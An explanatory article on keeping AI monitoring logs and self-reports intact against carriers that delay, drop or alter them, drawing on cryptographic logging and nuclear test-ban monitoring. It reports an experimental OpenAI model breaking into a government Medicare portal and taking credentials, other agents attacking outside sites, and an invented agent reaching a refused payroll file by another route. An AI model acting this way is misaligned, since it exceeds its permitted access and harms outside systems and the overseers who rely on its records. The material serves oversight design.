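# Protecting AI Monitoring Reports and Self-Reports from Intermediaries That Delay, Drop or Alter Them

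## The reporting path and the tools that protect it

A report about an AI system is a record that lets someone who was not watching learn what the system did. A monitoring report comes from something other than the model, such as a logging program. A self-report is the model's statement about its own conduct or state. Owners, developers, auditors and regulators depend on both, but seldom get them straight from the source. The sender is the component that first produces the report. It passes the report to intermediaries, the machines and people that carry or store it and could delay, drop or alter it before it reaches the recipient, the party meant to read it and act. Engineers have dealt with untrustworthy carriers for decades in banking, burglar alarms and arms control. AI adds a difficulty because the carrier is often the company whose system the report is about.

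### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, for internal use only and without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figures. According to OpenAI's account, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it then got into the non-public side of a Medicare statistics portal and searched internal files there for them. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a government agency, Services Australia, runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in late September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes his complaint that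 the company had taken "way too long" to inform his government.

How long is a matter of three dates, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* puts side by side: the model got in on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the government on 10 September. That makes 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, is more exact. The intrusion began between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August. The email to Services Australia went out at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time. (On a single clock the total is 83 days; the 84 comes from counting an American date to an Australian one.)

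That total combines two delays. The first, of up to 54 days, was in detecting the intrusion. OpenAI's staff eventually found it by reviewing old training and evaluation runs, but they started looking only after other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The second, of at least 29 days, was in forwarding the finding after people at OpenAI had it.

The two periods have different remedies. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff for urgent review. If true, that addresses most of the 54 days, but it would not have shortened the 29. For those, the company has offered a change of policy. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, having learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

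Services Australia was both the recipient of OpenAI's email and an intermediary between OpenAI and the rest of the government. OpenAI wrote to an address the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email in a daily check at 2.12 pm on 11 September, about 35 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) that afternoon, and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The responsible minister's advisers heard on 17 September and the Prime Minister's office on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. None of this looks like bad faith, but an unattended inbox can delay a report as much as a hostile intermediary can.

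### Who carries a report

For an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) running on somebody else's computers, the path looks roughly like this:

model → agent software → logging program → operator's storage → operator's staff → developer → regulator

The operator is the organisation that runs the machines the AI system works on. Sometimes a different organisation handles each stage. For example, a shop might use an agent that a cloud company hosts, built on a model that a laboratory trained. In the Medicare case, OpenAI handled every stage before the email reached the inbox in Australia. It built and ran the model, stored and reviewed the records, and wrote the email.

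This arrangement is normal because records of what an agent did are created where the agent runs, so whoever runs it holds them first. The law can add a second reason. Article 26(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work. Once the Act's duties for such systems apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, roughly the company that developed the system, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Informing the provider first makes sense because the provider can fix the fault, but it also gives the earliest notice to the party with the most to lose from the report. Because the deployer must also tell the authorities itself, a provider that withholds the report cannot stop it from reaching them.

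Article 73 of the same Act generally gives providers at most 15 days to report an incident, counted from when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of it. Such a deadline applies only to late forwarding. The Act does not cover the Medicare portal, but under a similar rule, OpenAI's 29 days would have exceeded the deadline, and the 54 days before them would not have counted.

Australia had no rule requiring AI developers to report breaches, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they decided for themselves whether to notify anyone. The government plans a bill in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory (CNA, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Voluntary reporting had already failed once, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published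 the story (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' accusation was about executives in general. The company also said that the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

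### What a carrier can do to a log

A small invented case helps to keep the attacks apart. A shop owner pays a hosting company to run an agent that handles her invoices. A logging program on the host's machine watches the agent and writes one record per action, and the host forwards the records to her. One morning there are eight:

1. The agent starts.
2. It reads the invoice folder.
3. It pays a supplier £400.
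4. It files the receipt.
5. It requests the payroll file and gets a refusal.
6. It opens the payroll file by another route.
7. It closes the payroll file.
8. It stops.

The host would prefer that the owner not learn about record 6. It has plenty of options.

- It can *alter* the record, so that "payroll file" becomes "invoice file".
- It can *forge* one that the logging program never wrote, for instance a note that the owner approved access to the payroll.
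- It can *replay* yesterday's log, from a day on which the agent only did invoices, and pass it off as today's.
- It can *reorder* the records and put the refusal after the opening and closing of the file, so that the agent seems to have stopped as soon as anyone objected.
- It can *drop* record 6 and deliver the other seven.
- It can *delay* the record for a month. The text is then true and complete, and too late to be of use.
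- It can *truncate* the log after record 4. What remains is an unremarkable morning with nothing missing from the middle.
- It can show a *split view*, in which the owner gets a log without record 6 and an auditor gets the full one. Each of them sees a log with no fault in it, and the trick works until they compare.

Dropping, truncating and long delay are all forms of suppression, that is, of keeping a report from its recipient.

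Two more failures look the same to the owner, although no carrier causes them. The logging program may not monitor the route the agent used to open the payroll file, so record 6 is never created. Or the record may be false at its source, so the owner receives a false report even if everything downstream works correctly. This can happen when a bug makes the program write "invoice file", or when the model gives a wrong account of its actions in a self-report.

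The Medicare email appears to contain a real example. OpenAI's security team wrote in it that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing sent to the minister on 18 September repeated the assurance. Ten days later OpenAI published a longer statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's summary of it lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying The Guardian Australia, adds that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of the email, with people checking the final text, though this may be unrelated to the discrepancy. The review may have missed the credentials, or OpenAI may have learned more in between. Either way, protecting the email in transit would not have helped, because it arrived exactly as OpenAI had written it. A second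 record that the sender does not control can help. Services Australia had its own server logs, and Information Age describes the agency's staff going through them to check that the model had done no more than OpenAI had admitted in the email.

### The basic tools

A cryptographic *hash* function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, changing one letter gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. If the shop owner has the true hash of record 6 from somewhere safe, she can hash the record she received and compare the two to see whether anyone altered it. The source matters because anyone can compute a hash without a secret. A host that carries both the record and its hash can change the record and compute a new hash to match.

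An *authentication code* adds the secret. The logging program and the owner share a key $k$. The program attaches a code $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$ to each message $m$, and the owner recomputes $t$ with her copy of the key. The usual construction, HMAC, hashes the message together with the key and then hashes the result with the key again:

$$\mathrm{HMAC}_k(m) = H(k_2 \,\|\, H(k_1 \,\|\, m)),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ means joining strings end to end, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are two padded versions of $k$. A host without the key can neither alter a record nor forge one. But the owner holds the same key, so the code convinces her and nobody else. If she takes the host to court over record 6, the host can reply that she wrote it herself.

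A *digital signature* removes that problem by using two keys. The logging program signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. An auditor or a judge can therefore verify record 6 without trusting the owner.

These protections fail if the host can read the signing key. On an ordinary computer it can, because the logging program runs in the host's memory, and the host can then copy the key and sign anything with it. To prevent this, designers seal the sender in hardware, place it on someone else's machine, or use a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to protect code and keys from the machine's own operator. A design's strength depends largely on who could get the key and who controls the data that reach the program before it signs them.

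Signatures give integrity, meaning that what the owner received is what the program sent. They don't give completeness, because valid signatures on seven records don't show whether there was an eighth. They don't give freshness either, because yesterday's log still carries valid signatures and could be sent again. To detect such a replay, the owner can use a *nonce*, a number used once. She sends a long random number $n$ to the logging program, which signs $n$ together with its report. Nobody could have prepared that signature before she chose $n$, so the answer cannot be an old one. This method works only when the owner requests a report. When reports come unprompted, the sender has to mark their order itself.

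A *sequence number* is a counter that goes up by one with each record and sits inside the signed text. If the owner receives records 5 and 7, she knows that record 6 existed. She can also detect reordered records and second copies of old ones, provided that the counter never starts again from one, a mistake that is easy to make when restarting after a crash. If the log is cut off after record 4, however, there is no gap, and she learns of the missing records only if a later one arrives. Many designs therefore add a heartbeat, a signal sent on a fixed schedule. To detect delay, the owner can compare a signed time in each record with when it arrived, as long as the host does not set the clock.

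A *hash chain* ties the records to one another. Starting from some agreed value $h_0$, the logging program computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

for each record $r_i$, so that $h_8$ depends on all eight records and on their order. Change a word in record 6 and $h_6$, $h_7$ and $h_8$ all change. Again the chain alone does not stop a host that holds the whole log, because the host can rewrite record 6 and recompute everything after it in a moment. The chain becomes useful when $h_8$ also sits somewhere beyond the host's reach, as an anchor: a hash of the log's current state, lodged with an outside party or in a public record. From then on one short string pins down the entire history up to that point. It pins down nothing later, and if the last anchor is $h_4$, the host can still cut the log after record 4 and the rest will verify.

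Chains have a practical drawback. To show an auditor that record 6 belongs to the log behind $h_8$, the host must hand over at least records 7 and 8 too, and in a log of a million records it may have to hand over nearly all of them. A *Merkle tree*, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, avoids this by hashing in pairs. For the eight records, first hash each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$. Then join neighbours and hash again:

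$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2),\quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4),\quad h_{56} = H(h_5 \| h_6),\quad h_{78} = H(h_7 \| h_8).$$

Do the same with those four to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and once more to get a single value, the root:

$$R = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}).$$

Suppose that the auditor holds $R$ and wants proof that record 6 is in the log. The host sends the record and three hashes, $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. The auditor then climbs the tree:

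1. Hash record 6 to get $h_6$.
2. Join $h_5$ and $h_6$ and hash them to get $h_{56}$.
3. Join $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$ and hash them to get $h_{5678}$.
4. Join $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, hash them, and compare the result with $R$.

If the two match, record 6 was among the records from which somebody computed $R$, in the sixth place. The three hashes are an *inclusion proof*. Its length grows with the logarithm of the log's size: 3 hashes for 8 records, 20 for about a million, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. (Real systems put one prefix on records and another on inner nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as a record.)

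The auditor also learns almost nothing about the other seven records, which matters when a log holds customers' data. But when records are short and predictable, anyone who holds $h_5$ can hash a few thousand likely sentences and see which one matches, so a careful design mixes a random value into each record before hashing it.

An inclusion proof can show that a record is in the tree, but not that one is missing. If the host leaves out record 6 before building the tree, the seven remaining records still produce a valid root. The tree does help detect split views, in which the host shows the owner and the auditor different logs. If only one of their logs omits record 6, their roots will differ, and they can discover this by comparing 32 bytes instead of two whole logs. They have to compare the roots over a channel the host does not run, and arranging this is harder in practice than the mathematics.

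### Seeing interference and stopping it

None of these tools can ensure that a report arrives. Suppose that every message from the logging program to the owner passes through the host. The owner receives nothing if the program never runs, and also nothing if it runs and signs eight records but the host discards them all. She can't tell these cases apart from what she receives, however the records are signed, because the host discards the signatures along with the records.

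Encryption narrows the host's options a little. If the host cannot read the records, it cannot easily single out record 6, though the records' size and timing may still give it a hint. It can still drop records blindly or drop all of them. An intermediary that controls every path can always stop delivery, so the realistic aim is to ensure that doing so leaves a trace, such as a gap in the record numbers, a missed signal or two roots that don't match.

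Silence leaves a trace of this kind only when the recipient expects a report. Services Australia had no schedule for hearing from OpenAI, so it could not tell the silence between 12 August and 10 September from four weeks in which nothing had happened.

The other solution is to open a reporting path that the intermediary does not control. In the German wiki case, that path ran through employees and a news agency. In some other incidents, it ran through outside researchers. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* mentions that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had identified earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents went after outside systems. One agent tried to get into a digital library at the University of New Mexico on 25 and 26 May and then flooded the university's server with requests. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had already been in touch with the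 university. But a second path helps little if the same people decide what to report through it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, nine days before the email and about three weeks after his security team had written up the intrusion. HotNews.ro notes that OpenAI was criticized for not raising the intrusion at that meeting.

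A gap in the records also doesn't prove interference. The shop owner who sees records 5 and 7 knows that 6 is missing, but she can't tell whether the host deleted it or a disk failed. If she treats every gap as an attack, she will soon start ignoring them, but excusing every gap would let the host delete records and blame disk failures. So the numbers and hashes need a rule, agreed in advance, about who has to explain a gap and how soon.

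## Nuclear test monitoring: signed sensor data sent from the host state

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, prohibits nuclear test explosions underground, in the oceans and in the atmosphere. To detect violations, the signatories planned the International Monitoring System, a network of 321 stations, most of which now work. Seismometers, underwater microphones and infrasound sensors pick up the waves from an explosion. Eighty radionuclide stations filter air for radioactive particles, and only they can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, run by the treaty's organisation (CTBTO), which passes the data on to member states.

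A network that covers the planet has to put sensors in countries with nuclear weapons, and those countries often supply the staff. In Russia the Defence Ministry runs the radionuclide stations and the CTBTO pays for them, as Bushuev and Lasica (2019) report in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* A government that wanted to test in secret would therefore have some of the best-placed instruments on its own soil and in the care of its own officials. The data may also cross more of the host's equipment on the way out. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, ten states carry station data over networks of their own before handing them to the organisation's links. (The gateway for AI data centres in a later section would sit in a similar position.)

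### What the host may read

A country monitoring nuclear tests places a sensor on a host country's territory. The monitor fears that the host will replace the readings with ones that hide a test. The host fears that the sensor will send other information along with the readings, so it won't accept a sealed device that transmits in a cipher it can't read. The host must therefore be able to read every message without being able to forge any. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on this problem long before there was a treaty.

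Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives a small example. The reading is 48 bits long. The sensor adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits, and the monitor accepts a message only if it decrypts to something that ends in 16 zeros. A host without the encryption key can do no better than send 64 bits at random, which will pass with probability

$$\frac{2^{48}}{2^{64}} = 2^{-16},$$

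or 1 in 65,536.

The host needs to read each message before it leaves the country. If one key both encrypts and decrypts, the host cannot have it in advance, because it could then forge messages. The monitor could hand over each key after its message has gone through, but by then anything hidden in the message has left the country. Using two keys, which is essentially a digital signature, solves this problem. The sensor encrypts with a secret key, and the host holds the matching decryption key from the start, so it can read each message before letting it out but cannot write one itself.

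Sharing a key among many states would be even worse, because Russia could then blame an awkward record on any state that held the key. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) therefore recommended public-key methods for multilateral treaties like this one, and signatures at all critical stations.

Simmons also found that signatures can carry contraband. In a scheme that Taher ElGamal had just published, the signer has a secret number $u$, and everyone knows a prime $p$ and a base $w$. To sign $m$, the signer picks a random $r$, computes $x = w^r \bmod p$, and solves

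$$m = ux + ry \pmod{p-1}$$

for $y$. The signature is the pair $(x, y)$. But nothing forces $r$ to be random. Put a secret message $m^*$ in its place, and anyone who knows $u$ can recover it (with some restrictions on the numbers) as

$$m^* = y^{-1}(m - ux) \pmod{p-1}.$$

The host verifies the signature, reads the innocent text and lets the message pass. Slides by Sandia National Laboratories, *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), list ECDSA as the network's signature method. ECDSA is related to ElGamal's earlier scheme and uses the same kind of random number. But the recipient needs the signing key to read the hidden message, and the stations' keys are generated inside a security token on site, so this channel is closed unless whoever built the token arranged otherwise.

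### From the sensor to Vienna

Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), most of them members of the organisation's staff, describe the data path in *CTBTO*. A seismic station sends its data in frames of a few seconds each. Each frame holds data from several channels, for example one for each direction of ground motion. The station signs each channel's data separately and then signs the whole frame. Radionuclide stations send one or two results a day by e-mail, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) showed that a standard for signed e-mail would work for them.

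The station's private key sits in a tamper-resistant hardware token that reports attempts to interfere with it. The station generates the key pair inside the token and uploads only the public key to a certificate authority, which certifies that the key belongs to the station. National data centres fetch the certificate from a directory and check it against a list of withdrawn certificates. They can then verify the signatures themselves, which matters because the data centre in Vienna is also an intermediary. In the 1990s, Draelos warned in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* that the Vienna centre could become a single point of failure. He also advised spreading trust in the keys over several parties. The CTBTO runs the key infrastructure itself, so member states still depend on it a good deal for trust in the keys.

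The data centre in Vienna sensibly does not use data with a failed signature to detect events, so corrupting a frame has the same immediate effect as dropping it. The host gains little by corrupting a frame, however, because the centre can see that the signature failed.

The newer of the network's two data formats gives each frame a sequence number so that missing frames can be detected. The station and data centre exchange lists of what they have sent and received, and the station resends any missing frames. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations must keep at least seven days of data in a local or national buffer for this purpose. After an outage they send the newest data first and work backwards, because the rules require 97% of the data to reach Vienna within five minutes of recording. A gap in the sequence may therefore only mean that older data is still waiting to be sent. It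 becomes more serious as the buffer runs out, since an outage longer than the buffer can cause permanent data loss even if nobody deliberately deletes anything.

Commands sent to the station need the same protection. A forged calibration command could take a detector out of service at a time the forger chose. Vienna therefore signs its commands, and the station verifies each one, carries it out and returns a response. Sandia's list of commands includes calibrations, background measurements, requests for a blank spectrum and key changes.

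The equipment is also kept in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch. Seismic and infrasound stations send the switch's status along with their data, so the host cannot withhold a report of an open door without also withholding data. Radionuclide stations send a message when the status changes. This is weaker on its own, because everything looks normal if the host drops that message. The protection then depends on the other status reports these stations send every two to six hours.

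### August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion occurred at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, acknowledged that nuclear workers had died. American specialists soon concluded that the cause was probably an accident with a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The explosion was not a nuclear test, but a broken reactor releases the same kinds of particles that the radionuclide stations collect.

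The Moscow Times (2019) counted seven such stations in operation in Russia, and five of them went silent. The dates below come from CTBTO statements reported by The Fiji Times, TASS, and Bushuev and Lasica. The plume dates come from a simulation that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published on 18 August.

| Station | Stopped sending | Plume due, in the simulation | Announced as back by 23 August |
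|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | No |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | No |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | No |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Yes, on 20 August |
| Peleduy | Before 20 August | – | Yes, on 20 August |

According to *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019), the CTBTO raised the matter with the station operators at once, but the public heard about it only when Zerbo spoke to the press and posted on Twitter, about eight days after the first two stations went silent. The Russian explanation was "communication and network issues". The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about (Reuters, *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline*, 2019). Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, then said that handing over the data was "completely voluntary". He had a legal point, since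 the treaty had not entered into force, but it was an odd one to raise if the cause was a network fault.

As for what arrived later, Zerbo announced on 20 August that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and were sending the data they had missed, and he praised the Russian operators' cooperation. His announcement did not cover Dubna, Kirov or Zalesovo, the three stations in the path of the simulated plume. On 23 August Dubna and Kirov had been missing for 13 days. The technical requirements for a radionuclide station allow at most seven days of downtime in a row. (How long a silence may last before somebody has to act on it is a question for the alarm lines in a later section.)

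The signatures didn't help here because no data arrived to verify. Staff in Vienna expected a result every day and a status report every few hours, so they could tell within hours or days that something was wrong, but not what it was.

Could it have been chance? Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would fail independently within days of each other. A rough version is easy to do. The rules require each station to deliver at least 95% of its data. Suppose that each of the seven is down 5% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that five or more are down on a given day is then

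$$\sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{7-k} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about six in a million. This disposes of five separate accidents. It does not dispose of one accident in a network that the stations share, and a network problem is exactly what Russia claimed. But a shared fault would also have to explain why the stations dropped out on different days, and why three of them stopped on the day the simulated plume was due or the day before.

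A particulate station collects air for 24 hours, leaves the filter for up to another 24 so that natural radioactivity can decay, and then measures it for at least 20. Dubna's result for air collected on 10 August would have been ready on about the 12th or 13th. If officials cut the station off on the 10th to hide something, they were acting on what they knew of the explosion and the wind, because the station had no finished reading of the plume yet.

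Deliberate silencing seems the likelier explanation, and the specialists whom Bushuev and Lasica interviewed were sure of it. They also suggested motives. The proportions of different isotopes in a plume can show what kind of device failed, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought that Russia wanted to hide how the missile's propulsion worked (The Moscow Times). None of this is proof, because the CTBTO's page on its data centre lists power cuts and rodents eating the cables among the ordinary reasons for a lost connection, and nobody outside Russia could inspect the link. Nor could anyone tell from the missing data what the plume contained.

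Late data would have only partly settled the question. A valid signature on a result that arrives two weeks late does not show when the station's key signed it. The measurement includes a timestamp, but if the host could feed altered data to the signing device during the outage, the altered result would also pass verification. Anne Pellegrino, another specialist interviewed by Bushuev and Lasica, thought the stations had probably kept recording and only stopped sending the results, in which case unaltered data existed somewhere in Russia.

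### The value of silencing one station

A host state gains less from cutting off a station if other stations detect the same event. Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, treat this overlap as a second safeguard alongside the signatures, because several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events that matter to the treaty. Even with no station in North Korea, the network detected the country's 2006 and 2009 tests.

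The overlap partly worked at Nyonoksa. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that four of the network's stations detected an event that coincided with the explosion. Waves from an explosion travel through ground and air far faster than a plume drifts, so switching off air samplers two days later could not undo that detection. But waves carry no isotopes, and in Zerbo's simulation the plume stayed almost entirely over Russian territory, where foreign samplers could not reach it. Data from the silent stations could have identified what kind of device had failed, and there was no good substitute for that data abroad.

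Roshydromet, Russia's state weather service, released some of the information that another branch of the state had apparently tried to withhold. It published a list of isotopes it had detected in the nearby city of Severodvinsk on the day of the explosion: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. These confirmed that nuclear fission was involved, although Pollack notes that they did not reveal much more.

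Comparing stations also helps detect a host that keeps the line open but sends false data showing nothing unusual. Sandia's slides pair the signatures with geophysical checks, in which analysts watch a station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with the rest of the network. A large earthquake on the other side of the world should reach every working seismometer at a predictable time. If a host plays an old recording into the digitiser, the quake will be missing from that station's data. An air sampler is harder to check this way because what it collects depends on the local wind.

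### What happens before the signature

By 1988 Simmons thought the problem was solved. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* he described chains of authentication in which each party needs to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetectably unless all the parties conspire. But he assumed that a sound measuring system already existed and that cheating could occur only in the data it produced.

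That assumption leaves out a lot, including tampering with a sample before it is measured. At a manual radionuclide station, an operator changes the filter every day and could put a clean filter in the detector instead of the used one. The station would then sign an accurate measurement of the clean filter. Automatic stations don't need an operator to change the filter, and sensors for air flow and filter position reveal cruder tampering. The network's laboratories can also remeasure a used filter, provided that the host sends the right one.

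Malicious software can also alter sensor data before it is signed, in which case the signature would still be valid. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads and assumed that a host state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. In one of their attacks, the host removes 10% of the gamma-emitting material from a warhead, and malicious code duplicates a random 10% of the detections during the inspection so that the warhead looks complete. The code replaces functions in a widely used numerical library and leaves the measuring program untouched, so a hash of that program would not change.

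More recent Sandia designs try to give the host fewer ways to interfere. The sensors that Brotz (2019) describes in *CoCIM Data Authentication* sign data at the source, number every message, and sit in an enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects tampering. The host can still break such a sensor, but the sensor then stops sending messages and can't be used to sign false data. That is an improvement only if someone treats missing messages as suspicious.

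Vavrek and colleagues propose a test instead. Before the equipment goes to the host, the inspector runs it through a secret, random sequence of settings, such as detector voltages and measurement times, and records the results. Afterwards the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences too large to be explained by the randomness of radioactive decay. The test detected both kinds of tampering they tried. But the host has to return the equipment before the second run, and a permanent monitoring station is not returned. Staff in Vienna can send the station a signed request for a calibration or a blank spectrum whenever they choose, but they have to rely on equipment in the host's custody to carry it out.

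## Audit logs on a machine that may be taken over

The nuclear monitoring stations keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant tokens, but a logging program on an ordinary server keeps its key in memory or in a file, where an intruder with administrator rights can copy it. The intruder can then sign false entries. They can also edit earlier entries that show how the break-in happened and sign them again with the same key.

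Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log that protects the entries written before a machine is taken over. They consider a machine that works mostly on its own and contacts a trusted computer now and then. One of their examples is an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, that a customer carries and a bank occasionally inspects. If the customer breaks into the wallet, the bank wants the log of the attempt to survive until the next inspection.

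Secure logging schemes protect the entries a machine wrote before an attacker took control of it. They don't try to protect later entries, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. An attacker who obtains the current key still cannot alter earlier entries without detection, a property called forward integrity. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining it for audit logs.

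### A new key for every entry

The logging program and the recipient start with a shared secret key, $A_1$. For each entry $r_j$ the program then does four things:

1. It extends a hash chain, $y_j = H(y_{j-1} \,\|\, r_j)$.
2. It computes an authentication code, $z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(y_j)$, and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$.
4. It erases $A_j$.

The recipient kept $A_1$ and can compute every later key by hashing. An intruder who finds $A_4$ can also compute the keys after it, but recovering $A_3$ would require reversing the hash function, which nobody knows a practical way to do.

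Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from $A_j$ and the type of entry. This stops the intruder from reading the old entries. It also lets the recipient give an auditor the keys to some types of entry without letting the auditor change those entries.

Suppose that a log ends up with five entries, and that an intruder takes over the machine after the third.

| Entry | Content | Key | Key at the time of the takeover | Can the intruder forge the entry? |
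|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts | $A_1$ | Erased | No |
| 2 | The agent reads the invoice folder | $A_2$ | Erased | No |
| 3 | Someone logs in from an unknown address | $A_3$ | Erased | No |
| 4 | Whatever the intruder likes | $A_4$ | In memory | Yes |
| 5 | Whatever the intruder likes | $A_5$ | Computable as $H(A_4)$ | Yes |

The intruder can't successfully reword entry 3, because the new text would need a code made with $A_3$. Deleting entry 3 and moving a later entry into its place also fails, because the recipient will check whatever is in third place with $A_3$. So the intruder can continue the log only by leaving the genuine record of the suspicious login in place.

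However, an intruder who gets control after the program has written entry 3 but before it has erased $A_3$ can still rewrite that entry, which is the one that matters most. The program must also leave no copies of erased keys, which is difficult because operating systems copy memory to disk and administrators take backups and snapshots of running machines. A single remaining copy of $A_1$ would let an intruder rewrite the whole log.

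The recipient has to check the log properly as well. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that since $y_5$ depends on all the entries before it, a correct code on $y_5$ vouches for all of them. But the intruder can change entry 3, recompute $y_3$, leave the old code $z_3$ where it is, and then write entries 4 and 5 with the proper keys. The chain is now consistent and $z_5$ is correct. Only $z_3$ is wrong, so the recipient has to check every code and not just the last one. Ma and Tsudik, who described this attack, call it delayed detection: an auditor who has only the last code checked accepts the false log, and the deception comes to light once the trusted computer has the full log and checks each code. (Encryption gives some extra protection here, because the intruder can't encrypt a new text with an erased key, so the changed entry would normally decrypt to gibberish.)

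### Cutting off the end

The intruder can more easily attack the log by only deleting entry 3. Entries 1 and 2 still carry correct codes, and neither refers to a third entry. The shortened log verifies because it is identical to the valid log that existed before the program wrote entry 3. An intruder has good reason to delete the newest entries, since they are the most likely to show the break-in.

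Key erasure does make truncation harder for the intruder to hide. Without $A_3$, nobody on the machine can write a new third entry, so a log cut back to entry 2 must end there for good. If a busy agent's log stops at 10.14 and never resumes, that should attract attention, but only from someone who expected more entries.

Schneier and Kelsey therefore give each log a formal beginning and end. At the start, the machine sends the first key to the trusted computer in a signed and encrypted message, and records the signed reply. After that, an intruder who deletes the whole file cannot pretend it never existed. When the log is finished, the machine writes a closing entry and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives later has no key, so they cannot cut the log short and write a new closing entry at an earlier point.

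This works well for finished logs. If the intruder arrives while the log is still open, as in the five-entry example, there is no closing entry to remove. The intruder can cut the log back to entry 2 and leave it unclosed, as if the machine had crashed. A closing entry therefore helps only if somebody investigates the logs that lack one.

Ma and Tsudik deal with open logs by merging all the codes into one. In the version that uses authentication codes, the program keeps a running value

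$$T_j = H\big(T_{j-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(r_j)\big)$$

and overwrites the previous one. After entry 3 the machine holds three entries, $T_3$ and $A_4$. To pass off the first two entries as the complete log, the intruder needs $T_2$. The program has overwritten it, and rebuilding it would take $A_1$ and $A_2$, which are gone too. So the intruder has to keep all three entries or hand over a log that fails the check.

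Keeping only the combined code has two drawbacks. A failed check doesn't show which entry is wrong, and verifying one entry means processing the entire log. Keeping the individual codes as well would solve both problems, but anyone could then combine the first two into $T_2$ and truncate the log to two entries, unless the scheme is extended to prevent it. An old backup also makes truncation possible, because a copy made when the log had two entries includes a valid $T_2$. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012) later pursued the same protection against selective deletion for small devices in *BAF and FI-BAF*, using signatures that anyone can verify.

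A simpler way to detect truncation is to make sure someone else already has the later entry. If the recipient holds entry 3, or just the hash $y_3$, they can tell that a log ending at entry 2 is incomplete. (The next section covers hashes stored outside the machine.) Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange chain values and record them in one another's logs, so an intruder would have to take over several machines to hide a truncation.

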